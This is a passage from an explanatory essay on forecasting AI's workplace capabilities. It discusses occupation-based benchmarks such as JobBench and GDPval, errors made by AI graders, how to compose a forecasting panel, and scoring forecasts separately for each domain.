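Wan and colleagues tried to fill in missing scores by starting with O\*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities instead of whatever was easy to test. They searched about 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for questions that matched these activities, and found at least 50 good questions for each of 143 activities (6.9%). To cover the rest, they had a language model play workers in each occupation and generate realistic requests. So far they have published results from 226 tests, each with 50 questions, on ten AI systems.

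The researchers estimate that their questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval. When they compared how the two sets of tests ranked AI systems in the same occupations, the average rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order. In most comparisons, the new tests predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did.

These results support using the cheap tests to compare current systems. They don't show that the tests improve forecasts, because nobody has yet used them to predict later progress. The tests also leave out physical work, because a chatbot must be able to answer every question in text.

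Job-based tests may add little to a general index when the aim is to rank AI systems. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) used the scores of 96 AI model versions on 12 benchmarks to predict each of four work-related benchmarks from the other 11. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. This gain disappeared when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods.

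However, Zhu first rescaled every benchmark to have the same average, which removes information about how hard each one is. Forecasters still need tests of the work itself to see how close AI is to a competent clerk.

### Having workers choose and grade the tasks

People who do a job can also say which parts of it a test should include. For *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) started from the WORKBank survey of the tasks that workers would like AI to take over, then recruited people with experience of the occupations to help write and review 130 tasks in 35 of them. Reporters wanted help checking facts, so one task requires the AI to reconcile several years of water-quality records. In the comparable GDPval task, the AI receives a packet of sources and must return an edited article.

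The choice of task made a large difference. GPT-5.4 matched or beat experts on 83% of GDPval tasks but scored only 38.9% on the harder half of JobBench, where the best system scored 45.9%. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because JobBench groups its marking criteria into chains and gives credit only when the AI meets every criterion in a chain. If an AI met 90% of the criteria and its mistakes were independent, it would get credit for only 59% of five-criterion chains.

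The best system scored lower on these tasks in computer and mathematical occupations (39.2%) than in business and finance (46.1%) or administrative work (47.8%). The software tasks may have been harder, and the harder half of JobBench has only 65 tasks in total. But these scores are a reason not to assume that AI is better at everything programmers do than at everything office workers do.

Li and colleagues kept a task in JobBench only if AI agents, over repeated attempts, had between them earned more than 90% of its marking points. This helps exclude impossible or badly written tasks, but it also excludes tasks beyond every current system, which matter most to a forecast about the last domain. JobBench also leaves out physical work and live collaboration. The researchers present it as a better target for developers and offer no evidence that it improves forecasts.

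Grading is another weakness, because random errors make AI look more even across domains than it is. The AI judge that Zeinali and colleagues used agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. If the experts were always right and the judge's mistakes were equally likely in both directions, a system that succeeded on 20% of tasks in one domain and 80% in another would appear to succeed on 37% and 63%. Human graders cost more and, as GDPval's graders showed, disagree with one another nearly as often as the AI judge disagreed with the experts.

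The human standard can also change when experts use AI. Zeinali and colleagues found that an AI system's work matched or beat that of experts working alone about twice as often as that of experts who had used AI. A forecast of "human-level" work should therefore specify which humans it means and what tools they use.

### Choosing a panel

Domains without scores still need human judgment, and a group usually judges better than one person. In the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Averaging helps because people's errors partly cancel out. If individual errors have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with one another, the average of n forecasts has an error of

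σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging 100 forecasts reduces the error by 90% if the forecasters' mistakes are unrelated, but by only 29% if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging therefore helps a panel most when its members are wrong for different reasons.

Mixing AI practitioners with economists may not provide enough variety, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that their beliefs don't differ systematically. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave different reasons, such as the decades electricity took to raise productivity, but these mostly concern adoption and growth.

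Nurses, electricians and lawyers would know more than AI practitioners about the domains that benchmarks miss. However, asking them for probabilities could make a panel's forecasts worse, since educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant in the 2022 tournament. A panel might do better if workers listed the hardest parts of their jobs and defined competent performance, AI practitioners estimated how fast AI is improving at those parts, and generalists turned the answers into probabilities. No published study appears to have tested this arrangement.

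A good general forecasting record isn't enough to identify the best panelists. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that exceptional forecasting ability in one domain doesn't necessarily carry over to others. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that began in 2021, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

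### Scoring each domain separately

An overall score can hide such differences. The AI Digest's survey for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in several areas. Three of these questions had a clear answer:

| Risk rating | Median probability of a rise | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Rose | 0.16 |
| Acting autonomously | 65% | Rose | 0.12 |
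| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Rose | 0.49 |

The average score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time, though the forecasters did fairly well on the two risks closest to software and badly on the one that depends largely on biology. Epoch AI thinks the forecasters underestimated how much AI could help people without specialist training. But one question isn't enough to show that forecasters are weak in a domain, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 30% will score 0.49 three times in ten. Showing that would take dozens of questions in each domain.

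Lee (2026), in *Position*, proposes competitions in which teams would forecast the same outcomes from the same data. Organisers would score the forecasts repeatedly, by occupation and by how far ahead the teams were forecasting. Labour market specialists would choose the outcomes, and people who know each occupation would lead the design of the tests. Lee reports no forecasting results, so the case for these competitions rests on the success of shared tasks in other fields, such as the ImageNet contest in image recognition.

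Most of the outcomes that Lee suggests, including employment and wages, depend on adoption as well as capability, and some would take years to settle. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments about milestones 6 to 24 months away. Forecasters could predict, for instance, whether experienced lawyers will prefer an AI's contracts to a colleague's in a blind comparison by the end of next year. Settling an equivalent question about home care would require a robot, a willing patient and judges who watch the work in person, so it would cost far more than settling another question about code.
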